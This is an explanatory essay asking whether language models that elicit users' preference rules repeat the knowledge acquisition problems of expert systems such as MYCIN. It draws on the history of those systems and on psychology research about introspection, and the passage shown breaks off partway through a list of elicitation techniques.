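# Does eliciting preference rules from users repeat the knowledge acquisition failures of expert systems?

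## What did knowledge engineers do, and what does preference rule elicitation do now?

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to problems that a human expert would otherwise handle. University researchers built the first ones in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Companies began building their own in the 1980s and later abandoned most of them.

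The knowledge in these programs came mainly from people. A knowledge engineer sat with a physician or a chemist, asked how they reached their conclusions, and turned the answers into statements a program could apply. Knowledge acquisition is the broader term for getting knowledge from experts, texts or data into a form a program can use.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do something much like that job. A model interviews a user, or reads the choices and edits the user has made, and writes down what the user seems to want in a few plain sentences. Each sentence is a preference rule, and the list is a preference rule set. A model then consults the list whenever it makes a decision for the user. Both jobs center on elicitation, which means drawing knowledge or preferences out of a person through questions or tasks.

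Language model researchers have noticed the resemblance. *BC Protocol* (2026), a paper on recording experts' reasoning as training data, traces its problem back to the knowledge engineers of the 1980s and argues that two things have changed. Experts can now answer in ordinary language, without anyone translating their answers into if-then rules, and language models handle open-ended situations better than expert systems did. This argument is about expertise, and it may or may not apply to preferences. Testing whether it does requires a fairly exact description of both procedures.

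### The parts of an expert system

The usual example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, wrote that many would regard MYCIN as the first expert system. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, instead gives DENDRAL as the first. DENDRAL was an earlier Stanford program that worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements.

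Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe describe MYCIN's origins in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of their 1984 book. Buchanan was a computer scientist, and Shortliffe was a medical student who had recently discovered artificial intelligence. With Stanley Cohen, the medical school's chief of clinical pharmacology, they first planned a program to flag inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. They soon saw that recognising a bad prescription required a good deal of knowledge about what a good one would be. So they decided to build a consultation program, and Cohen and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician, supplied the medical knowledge.

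MYCIN had two main parts, a rule base and an inference engine. The rule base held the medical knowledge, mostly as conditional statements of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C." The inference engine was a separate program that determined which rules to apply and in what order, and it contained no medical knowledge. A user interface handled the dialogue with the physician.

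The inference engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and then checked their conditions. The physician's answers and the test results settled some conditions directly. The engine treated the others as new goals and looked for further rules that would settle them. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) includes part of such a consultation. Rule 37 gave strong evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) that an organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it was Gram-negative (a result on the standard staining test for bacteria), was rod-shaped, could live with or without oxygen, and had not been caught in hospital. The consultation had already established the stain and the shape, and rule 27 established the oxygen condition. The program then asked the physician whether the patient had caught the organism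 in hospital. The physician could type WHY to see the rule that the program was trying to apply.

In the earliest version of DENDRAL, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the code, so each new element or isotope meant rewriting that code. MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from its inference engine, so knowledge engineers could add a rule without changing the engine. They could even replace the infection rules with others. PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests, ran on MYCIN's inference engine with 55 rules of its own. Inference engines without rules, called shells, later sold widely. Shadbolt quotes the computer scientist Alan Bundy, who in 1987 described the typical British commercial system as a fault-finding program with fewer than 100 rules, running on a PC.

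### How a rule went in, and what happened next

Buchanan and Shortliffe reproduce the entry of one rule in *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter of the same book. The example comes from the 1974 version of MYCIN. The knowledge engineer typed a two-letter command for a new rule, and the program numbered it RULE200 and prompted for conditions one at a time. The engineer typed four in more or less ordinary English, then a conclusion, that the organism was probably a bacteroides (a kind of gut bacterium). The program asked for a certainty from 1 to 10 and the engineer entered 9. MYCIN translated all this into its internal code, translated the code back into English, and asked whether it had understood. In condensed form, the version it printed was:

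- **If** site of culture = blood; stain = Gram-negative; shape = rod; oxygen use = anaerobic; point of entry = gastrointestinal tract
- **Then** identity = bacteroides, certainty 0.9

The four conditions became five because the program stored stain and shape separately, while the engineer had typed them together as "gram negative rod". The engineer's fourth condition began "you think", which made the organism's point of entry a matter of opinion. The stored rule treats it as a fact about the organism, a smaller change that is easier to miss. The engineer answered YES, and the rule went into the rule base.

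A single rule took a minute or two to type. The work lay in what came before and after. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe a cycle that knowledge engineer and expert repeated throughout MYCIN's development:

1. The expert proposes a new rule or a correction.
2. The knowledge engineer edits the rule base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether the program still handles them properly.
4. If an old case has gone wrong, the two of them discuss it and go back to step 1.
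5. The expert tries the revised program on new cases until a problem turns up.
6. After a substantial number of new cases without a problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

Step 3 is what programmers now call a regression test. After a change, they rerun the cases that used to work to see whether any have broken. The MYCIN group kept an indexed library of test cases for this and ran them in batches overnight. The batch program recorded every difference in the advice, and the knowledge engineer reviewed the record to judge whether the new rules had done harm.

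For step 5, the expert needed something to react to. At each meeting, Shortliffe could show Cohen and Axline the consequences of the rules they had stated, and Buchanan and Shortliffe count this among the main reasons for the project's early success. Feigenbaum describes a similar process with PUFF, whose expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated to see a wrong diagnosis follow logically from the rules so far.

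The group also tried to automate part of the knowledge engineer's job. When an expert disagreed with one of MYCIN's diagnoses, a program called TEIRESIAS took the expert back through the chain of rules behind it, found the step where the expert thought the reasoning went wrong, and helped to repair or add a rule there. Buchanan and Shortliffe considered the experiment a success, though their infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

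Much of the work fell outside this cycle. Before it could start, the engineer and the expert had to agree on the relevant concepts and how they related to each other, which Buchanan and Shortliffe call the most difficult part of knowledge acquisition. The engineer knew far less about the field than the expert at the start, and the vocabulary that experts use with novices was probably too crude for the program. Vlaanderen's 1990 survey, *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, names interviewing as the most common method and lists questions the engineer had to settle early, such as which data are given and which the expert infers. In MYCIN's early years, the engineers also spent much of their time rewriting the program because the experts kept suggesting kinds of knowledge that it could not yet handle.

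### The bottleneck claim

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the claim that acquiring knowledge limited expert systems more than computing power or inference methods did. Feigenbaum usually gets the credit for it. Vlaanderen found that most authors quoted either his 1977 paper or a 1983 textbook by Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues, and citations are still split. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases through dialogue, cites Feigenbaum, while *BC Protocol* cites Hayes-Roth. Buchanan and Shortliffe trace the idea to a 1970 paper by the DENDRAL team.

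Feigenbaum's paper mentions the problem almost in passing, while explaining why his group had written META-DENDRAL, a program that derived rules from recorded measurements instead of from what chemists said (a method now known as rule induction). One reason was that acquiring specialist knowledge had become "the bottleneck problem" in building systems for practical use. The remark matters because Feigenbaum also claimed that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from the specialist knowledge it holds and only secondarily from its method of inference. If that is right, a faster computer or a better inference engine helps little, and progress depends on people getting the rules out of experts.

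The same paper reports that PUFF reached its working state with less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. PUFF was a favourable case, with a narrow task, a ready-made engine and 100 carefully chosen patient records, but it still shows that not every rule base took years. The bottleneck claim therefore makes more sense as a claim that knowledge acquisition held up the other steps.

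It also treats two difficulties as one. The first is getting knowledge into the program, as with the atomic weight of carbon. The second is getting it out of the expert, who, Feigenbaum wrote, "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Separating the rules from the engine helped with the first. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that it simplified knowledge acquisition, but less than they had hoped, and that they turned their attention from the mechanics of editing rules to what the rules contained.

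### Evidence, rules, executor

Most versions of preference rule elicitation have the same three steps. Somebody collects evidence of what a user wants, a language model writes rules from that evidence, and a model or procedure called the executor applies the rules to new cases to produce decisions. The executor corresponds to MYCIN's inference engine.

Take an invented user, Ruth, who handles bookings for a community hall and has a language model draft her email replies. Her assistant holds three rules:

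1. Keep replies under 100 words.
2. Always explain a refusal.
3. Never use exclamation marks.

The rule about refusals might come from a conversation in which the model asks how Ruth likes to turn people down and she says she always gives a reason. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents a system of this kind, CLIPR, in which a model asks questions and compiles the answers into a numbered list. When asked about drinks with a meal, one user replied "Cold, always", and the model added a rule to serve drinks cold.

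Suppose Ruth may never have mentioned exclamation marks, but when the assistant sometimes offers her two drafts, she keeps picking the one without them. A model can look at a batch of such choices and propose reasons for them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) set out this approach for whole datasets of choices. Papers in this line call the rule set a constitution and its rules principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two roles, both filled by language models. A discoverer reads sample pairs and proposes candidate rules. An annotator applies each candidate to each pair and votes for the first option, the second, or "not applicable". The researchers then build the rule set by repeatedly adding the candidate that most improves its predictions of the recorded choices. In their experiments they stopped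 at 30 rules.

The limit on length could come from edits. Ruth's assistant writes 160 words, she cuts them to 80 before sending, and this happens several times. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tested a method that relies on such changes alone. In round $t$ the model produces a draft $y_t$, the user turns it into $y'_t$, and the cost of the round is the edit distance between them,

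$$c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t),$$

the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that changes one into the other. When the cost exceeds a set threshold, a language model receives both versions and writes a description of the preference that would best explain the changes. When it does not, the method keeps the description that produced the draft. For the next email it retrieves the descriptions attached to the most similar past situations, merges them into one, and puts the result in the drafting model's instructions. The aim is to bring down the total cost over all rounds.

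Email writing was one of the two tasks in that study. The language model GPT-4 simulated the user, whose preferences varied with the occasion. The user wanted emails with news for friends to be informal and have no closing, and reports to superiors to be structured and respectful. Gao and colleagues therefore stored each description with the situation it came from. Ruth's list records neither the situation behind each rule nor whether she stated the rule explicitly or a model guessed it from her behaviour.

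Now a judo club emails to ask for a Saturday that is already taken. In the simplest arrangement, the executor is a language model that is given the three rules and the email and writes the reply. The model reads the rules as a person would, rather than matching stored conditions as MYCIN did, and it has to decide for itself what counts as explaining a refusal. A simpler executor is also enough when the task is to choose between two options. Clifford and colleagues tried several, including a majority vote among the rules that apply and a procedure that follows the applicable rule with the best past accuracy.

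Ruth's rules are less detailed than RULE200, which has five conditions and a number for its strength. "Never use exclamation marks" has no conditions and no number, and only the rule about refusals contains anything like an "if". But nobody had to translate Ruth's wishes into a vocabulary that a programmer had fixed beforehand, like the stains and shapes in RULE200. Allen, Stork and Groth (2023), in *Knowledge Engineering using Large Language Models*, describe traditional knowledge engineering as turning natural language into formal language. They suggest that language models could remove the need for the formal language, since the knowledge can stay in ordinary words and the model can reason from those.

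### When a rule counts as wrong

MYCIN's rules were checked against expert opinion about a matter of fact, the cause of a patient's infection. Day to day, engineers questioned a rule if it worsened the advice on an old case or led to a conclusion that the expert rejected. For a broader check, the Stanford group asked a panel of outside experts to rate the program. Feigenbaum reports that in 90 percent of the cases, most of the judges rated its decisions as the same as their own or as good. He also reports that PUFF's diagnoses on 150 new cases agreed with the expert's between about 90 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match was required.

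No panel can overrule Ruth on how she likes her emails. The only available check is Ruth herself, through what she accepts, rejects, picks or rewrites. For choices between two options, Clifford and colleagues use reconstruction accuracy, the share of held-out choices (ones that played no part in writing the rules) that the rule set and its executor predict correctly:

$$RA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

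Here $y_i$ is the option the person chose in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the executor's prediction, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores about one half. The score depends on both the rules and the executor, so a low score does not by itself show which is at fault. For edits, the corresponding measure is how much the user still has to rewrite. CLIPR's users accept or reject each decision. The system adopts a revised rule set only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions they have already judged, which is close to step 3 of the MYCIN cycle.

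| | Expert systems, 1970s and 1980s | Preference rule elicitation now |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | A specialist, with help from textbooks and recorded cases | The user, through conversation, choices between answers, or edits |
| **Interviewer** | A knowledge engineer, sometimes with software tools | A language model; with choices or edits there may be no interview |
| **Form of the rules** | If-then statements in a fixed vocabulary, in MYCIN with a certainty attached | Sentences in ordinary language, often with no conditions and no weights |
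| **Executor** | An inference engine that matches conditions and chains rules together | Usually a language model that reads the rules alongside the case; sometimes a vote or another fixed procedure |
| **A rule counts as wrong when** | The program's advice on old or new cases departs from what experts judge correct | The resulting decisions fail to match what the user chooses or accepts, or the user has to rewrite them |

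## Why were most early expert systems abandoned?

The main evidence comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), which used telephone calls to trace an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Companies had built these systems in the early and mid-1980s. Between 1987 and 1992, they abandoned most of them or let them fall out of use, while about a third continued to thrive.

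Gill concluded that the systems were abandoned mainly for managerial reasons, not because of their technical performance or a failure to meet economic objectives. In some cases, users did not accept the system or the company could not keep its developers. In others, the move from development to maintenance went badly or the organisation's priorities changed.

*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes Gill's sample as systems that were initially reported as successes. A project that collapsed because nobody could get usable rules out of the expert would probably never have reached the catalogue. Gill's figures therefore help explain why working systems were abandoned, but they can't be used to estimate how many projects failed before they worked.

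Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate. Suppose the only person who understands a set of 400 rules takes another job, and the successor is afraid to touch them. A manager would probably record this as a staffing problem, but it is also a technical problem, because only the rules' author could safely change them.

### Forecasts and sales

High early forecasts are a large part of why people think expert systems collapsed. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 projection that the whole artificial intelligence market would grow from $719 million that year to about $4.2 billion in 1990, and that expert systems would grow from $74 million to $810 million. Gill reports that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

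The largest item in the 1985 projection was special computers for AI work, which accounted for $1.57 billion of the 1990 total, nearly twice as much as expert systems. Most of these were workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers favoured. *Expert systems—the second wave* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988) reports that their leading maker, Symbolics, was the biggest company in artificial intelligence until its business fell sharply in 1987–88. Developers had found they could manage with ordinary computers, and few companies wanted to pay $50,000 a copy for software that one person would use. That part of the shortfall has little to do with whether rules can capture an expert's knowledge.

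Sales of the software were disappointing too. A trade newsletter made annual estimates for the United States, and Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) compares its own predictions for 1989 with what it thought had happened:

| Software for building expert systems, US, 1989 | Predicted sales | Estimated sales | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
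| Mid-sized tools, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 copies | 4,500 copies | $30 million |
| Mainframe tools | 400 copies | 237 copies | $22 million |

The newsletter's editors warned that they believed the overall picture was correct, but not any single number. Even so, $52 million is far below the $570 million the 1985 projection gave for expert systems in 1989. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the projection could have included custom development and services.

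The same newsletter reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, so the vendors' troubles did not necessarily extend to their customers. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues at the consultancy Ovum had also expected growth of more than 30 percent a year well into the 1990s. But the expert systems industry did not recover. When Gaines looked up the makers of more than 60 expert system shells in 2000, most no longer existed, and the survivors had generally moved into e-commerce. One exception was Gensym, which had revenues of $36 million and whose products included a shell called G2.

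### What companies were using

The famous systems were unusually large and ambitious. Johnson's 1984 Ovum report, *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, listed over 180 experimental projects and demonstrations from 95 organisations in the United States and Britain. Perhaps 20 had reached routine use, and almost all of those were small, generally taking six person-months or less to develop. Buchanan's *Expert systems: working systems and the research literature* (1986) listed about 60 systems in field tests or routine use.

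Surveys from later in the decade found many more systems, most still modest. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) counted only a few successful large-scale applications but many small ones that brought business benefits. In 1983 it had advised most organisations to keep to small experiments, valuable mainly as education, but by 1987 it considered the technology ready for serious use.

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's *Expert systems in UK business* updated a 1984 survey by approaching 15 British organisations. The most experienced companies had 8 to 12 applications in operation. A typical application had taken between three person-months and two person-years to build, and most were what the earlier survey had called "Simpler Expert Systems". The authors had picked organisations likely to have interesting experience, so the average British company had presumably done less.

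By early 1990, Cutter Information Corp. put the number of American expert systems at several hundred medium to large ones and several thousand smaller ones, for tasks such as help desks and equipment repair. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 business systems in use. Those records are good evidence that many systems worked at some point, but weaker evidence that they lasted, because people rarely publish papers about shutting a system down. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found that they used the technology very little, and often in routine roles.

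It seems that companies dropped most of the first wave of expert systems and that the technology remained a minor tool, although some of the systems did work.

### MYCIN on the ward

MYCIN went unused even though it gave good advice. Feigenbaum's 90 percent figure came from an early evaluation. In a harder test published in 1979, eight outside specialists rated prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from MYCIN and which from Stanford physicians. They judged 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford faculty members.

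Physicians never used MYCIN routinely. The usual explanation is that it was impractical. The program ran on a large shared computer with no link to the hospital's records, so the physician had to type in answers to a long series of questions. A consultation could take half an hour, a long time for a physician with a full ward. PUFF, an offshoot of MYCIN for lung disorders, did go into routine use at a hospital in San Francisco. It used tests the laboratory had already done and drafted a report for a physician to check, so it added little to anyone's work.

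Physicians may also have had reservations about how MYCIN reasoned. In *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) call it a shallow system because most of its chains of reasoning were short, and add that it had no model of how a disease produces its symptoms. That gave physicians some reason to be wary of its advice on unusual patients. But the specialists in the 1979 test rated its advice at least as highly as the faculty's, so poor advice on ordinary cases is unlikely to explain why it was abandoned.

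MYCIN was also a research project, whose success did not depend on a hospital adopting it. Medical diagnosis was a major theme among the projects Johnson listed, partly because research money was readily available. Few of the medical systems were in routine use.

### The rival explanations

Nurminen and colleagues give a better view of the decline from inside a company than surveys, which report percentages and categories. They describe eight expert systems that Nokia's research center began between 1986 and 1990, and which they had worked on themselves. Five of the eight did planning or configuration, and only one was outside engineering.

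CabCon, which designed cables, fit its users' work poorly. Customers wanted more kinds of cable than its rules could generate. Engineers might have tolerated this if they could have corrected the proposed designs easily, but CabCon had no graphical interface, and adjusting its output by hand was clumsy. The system remained in limited, mostly experimental use until 1996. In *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, O'Keefe and Preece describe a related problem, in which users looked for ways around programs that tried to impose a way of making decisions.

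RFT, a design tool for radio circuits, is a clearer example of a system that was hard to maintain. Its developers wanted to collect design rules from experienced engineers for less experienced ones to use, which proved extremely difficult. Nurminen and colleagues report that a prototype was relatively easy to create and that the trouble began with updating and maintaining the rules. The design rules never reached wide use, though RFT's graphical interface was still in use more than a decade later.

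It is less certain how hard expert systems were to maintain in general. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought maintenance was a serious responsibility, but far less onerous than maintaining large programs in COBOL, the standard business language of the time. Nurminen and colleagues concluded that if-then rules are harder to maintain than most other ways of representing knowledge. Both could be right. Rules often seem manageable when there are only 50 of them and the person who wrote them is nearby, and the British applications were mostly small and recent. The Nokia researchers could look back over more than ten years.

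That person often left, which relates to Gill's point about developers. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a 1996 study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one developer. If that developer resigned, the company could lose the only person who understood the system. The DuPont study also complicates Gill's account, because it found no evidence that backing from managers made systems more successful. Perhaps a program that one employee writes for a local problem does not need much backing.

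Some systems were abandoned for reasons unrelated to their quality. DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, handled several hundred deliveries before Nokia stopped using it when the fixed-exchange business shrank. O'Keefe and Preece describe this as a common reason for abandoning a system: its task changes or stops mattering, so the system is no longer useful.

Inflated expectations did damage even where the technology worked. Digital Equipment Corporation three times nearly cancelled R1, a program for configuring computer orders that later became one of the field's best-known successes. Bobrow and colleagues blame the name "expert system" for leading people to expect an instant expert when the prototype was still making mistakes. In *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995) thought companies should better manage users' expectations,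 the choice of experts and the effects on users' jobs. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues reported that overselling had given the whole area a bad name and that some vendors had begun to avoid the label "expert system".

Conventional software then took over much of the work. At Nokia, developers moved several of the systems from Lisp to ordinary languages such as C. O'Keefe and Preece note that Crystal's makers first sold it as a tool for building expert systems and later as a rule-based fourth-generation language, a kind of high-level language for business programming. Gaines argues that much of the apparent decline was absorption of this kind. Companies kept writing rules, but they called them business rules and stored them in a layer of their ordinary database systems. Companies that could not recruit enough skilled people could train their own staff online or let them find an expert by email.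 This probably explains why the label "expert system" disappeared better than it explains why Gill's companies gave up particular systems before 1992.

### Did tacit knowledge kill the field?

A common, simpler explanation is that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words. On this account, the systems failed because their rules left out what mattered most. *AI memories*, a set of recollections about the software industry, similarly criticizes the assumption that the required rules already existed in experts' heads.

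If this were the whole explanation, finished systems should mostly have given poor advice. Gill's results and MYCIN's evaluation are evidence against that. In some cases the transfer plainly succeeded. Gaines quotes an account from the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert called Phil used to check data from a fermentation plant. Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that the expert system drew the same conclusions from the same data. It freed 40 hours of Phil's time a month, and it paged Phil or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or could not reach a firm conclusion.

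If tacit knowledge was the problem, rules should also have worked well where the knowledge was already written down, but the evidence for this is mixed. MATIAS, which Nokia's researchers built for a Finnish bank, assessed applications for farm loans. Most of the knowledge it needed was in existing policies and regulations, and it was the only deployed system of the eight that used if-then rules successfully. That fits the tacit knowledge explanation quite well. But MATIAS needed a few thousand rules to express those documents, and it still had what Nurminen and colleagues call the usual problems of checking and maintaining a large rule base, which were not caused by tacit knowledge.

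Some people in the field doubted that knowledge acquisition was such an obstacle. Cullen and Bryman argued in 1988 that the bottleneck was overstated. In the mid-1990s, O'Keefe and Preece wrote that in their experience knowledge acquisition was "generally do-able", if slow and frustrating, and that the trouble was often getting interviews with busy people. But their paper also lists difficulties in acquiring knowledge among the impediments to success, and people who have completed several systems may be more optimistic than people whose projects were never finished.

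Those missing projects are the best remaining argument that knowledge acquisition was the bottleneck. As late as 1988, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues complained that too many projects still ended without a useful working system, although they did not say how many had failed for lack of knowledge. Companies may also have avoided the problem by choosing easy subjects. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins describe the expertise that an application needs as rules of thumb "confidently held by a reasonably articulate authority". If companies mostly picked tasks with an expert like that, tacit knowledge would have kept expert systems small and simple without appearing in Gill's survey as a reason for abandoning them.

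The difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts probably limited what companies attempted, but it seems to explain much less about why they gave up systems that already worked.

### Which causes could apply to preference rules

Several of these failures do not depend on 1980s technology. Ruth, the bookings manager with three rules for her email assistant, may be unable to explain how she decides what to change in a draft. Her rules may not cover the next unusual request, just as CabCon's did not cover every cable. If the list grows to 60 rules, some may conflict, and she may no longer know which ones help. Her preferences can also change without her updating the list. She may even abandon the assistant because, like MYCIN, it takes too much time to use. Answering its questions or correcting its drafts may take longer than writing the email.

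Other causes mostly do not apply to preference rules. Ruth does not need a Lisp workstation or a $50,000 tool, and the finances of companies like Symbolics do not affect the quality of her rules. She also does not have to find and retain a knowledge engineer. People may well expect too much of language models, but that would make them disappointed with any assistant, with or without a list of rules.

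It is less clear whether user acceptance would be a problem again. Expert systems usually required people to work by one other person's rules. Ruth supplies the rules she has to live with, so much of that conflict disappears. It could return if the community hall made her list the standard for all its staff, or if she left and somebody else inherited it.

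## Can people state the rules behind their own judgements?

Tacit knowledge may not explain why companies gave up working systems, but it could still spoil Ruth's rules. The argument that people cannot fully explain what they know is older than expert systems. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but cannot say how they do it.

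Polanyi also noted that police had begun showing witnesses collections of noses, mouths and other features. By choosing among these, witnesses could put together a likeness of a face they could not describe. This method drew out some of what a direct question had missed, but Polanyi pointed out that witnesses still could not say how they matched the pictures to their memory of the face.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar argument against expert systems. *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, describes five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An expert driver sees what the situation requires and acts without consulting rules. If that is right, an expert pressed for rules will fall back on the ones they learned as a beginner, and the knowledge engineer will build a program that performs like a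 beginner.

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that some knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any individual. In the 1970s, he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. Collins later distinguished bodily knowledge, such as balancing on a bicycle, from collective knowledge, such as riding it in traffic, which depends on conventions that vary between cities and change over time. A rider keeps up with those conventions by living among people who follow them. Ruth's sense of how blunt she can be with a local judo club is probably collective knowledge too.

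People may be unable to state what they know at all, able to state it but not in answer to a direct question, or ready to answer but mistaken. If Ruth cannot put a preference into words, a model will have to learn it from her choices. If she can, but "How do you like your emails?" does not bring it to mind, a better question might. If she is mistaken, further questions could produce more wrong rules without her or the model detecting the errors. Polanyi and Dreyfus mostly argued that some knowledge cannot be stated, while the experiments mostly test the other two possibilities.

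### Mistaken reports

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and when they suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

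In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related word pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but almost none gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

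People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common-sense theories about what makes a story moving rather than observing their own thinking. On this view, people's reports are accurate when the real cause is one that anybody would guess.

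Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, tried knowledge elicitation on people who knew nothing about the field, and who still produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A plausible set of rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules came from expertise. If Ruth tells a model that her emails should be clear and friendly, she may be describing her own preferences or just saying what anyone would say about emails.

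There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants' beliefs about what the experimenters wanted could explain the new data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding.

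The stocking experiment is also an odd guide to preference rules. The rule "Prefers whatever is on the right" would have accurately predicted those shoppers' choices, but none of them would have wanted an assistant to follow it. It would be more serious if people were wrong about the qualities they do care about.

### When people report accurately

Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) offers a theory of when to trust what people report. People can report what they are attending to, and saying it aloud while they work requires little more than putting it into words. Reports become unreliable when the questioner asks about something the person never attended to, such as the motive for a habit, or asks for a general account of many past cases. The person then has to infer an answer instead of remembering one. Ericsson and Simon explained Nisbett and Wilson's results this way.

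If Ericsson and Simon are right, "What are your rules for choosing an antibiotic?" is a poor question to ask a doctor. It is better to ask "What are you looking at now?" while the doctor has a patient's chart on the desk. The second question helps less with very experienced people, because repeated thought processes tend to become automatic, as Ericsson and Simon noted, and leave few intermediate steps to report. Dreyfus made a similar claim about experts, but Ericsson and Simon derived theirs from a theory of memory.

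Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's knowledge of something much closer to preference rules. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with each option described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated from the choices.

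Reported and estimated weights matched well. Their correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies on homes and 0.57 in the study on films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving such people out only lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about whether they had used particular shortcuts to combine the attributes. Other people who saw all the same choices, and earned money for accuracy, were worse than the choosers at identifying how the choosers had decided. So the choosers seem to have known something they could not have inferred just from watching themselves.

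I don't think this shows that Ruth can dictate her rules, because the researchers supplied the nine attributes and the options differed only in those. A model that interviews Ruth has no such list. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought that agreeing on the relevant concepts was the hardest part of building MYCIN, and in these experiments the researchers had already chosen the concepts before participants began.

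Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's stated priorities with how they scored real text. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, such as being factual or creative, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that did better on text measures designed to capture it. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as strongly associated with participants' scores as those measures were.

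Concrete requests were more informative. People who had written that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. This suggests that a rule is more reliable when it names something visible in the answer. An executor can probably learn something about Ruth from her limit of 100 words, but it would learn almost nothing from "Be helpful", since participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 on average.

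### Do better questions help?

Asking experts outright is only one way to learn what they know. In *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995) sort the methods into studying the expert's usual tasks, interviewing, and setting contrived tasks that reveal reasoning without necessarily asking about it. The police method in Polanyi's example is a contrived task, and so is asking Ruth to choose between two drafts.

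Burton and colleagues compared four techniques:

- **Structured interview:** the engineer works through a planned set of questions.
- **Protocol analysis:** the expert thinks aloud while working on a case, and the engineer extracts rules from the transcript.
- **Card sort:** the expert sorts cards that name items in the field into piles and explains how the piles differ.
- **Laddered grid:** the engineer asks for examples, subtypes and the differences between them, and builds up a hierarchy.

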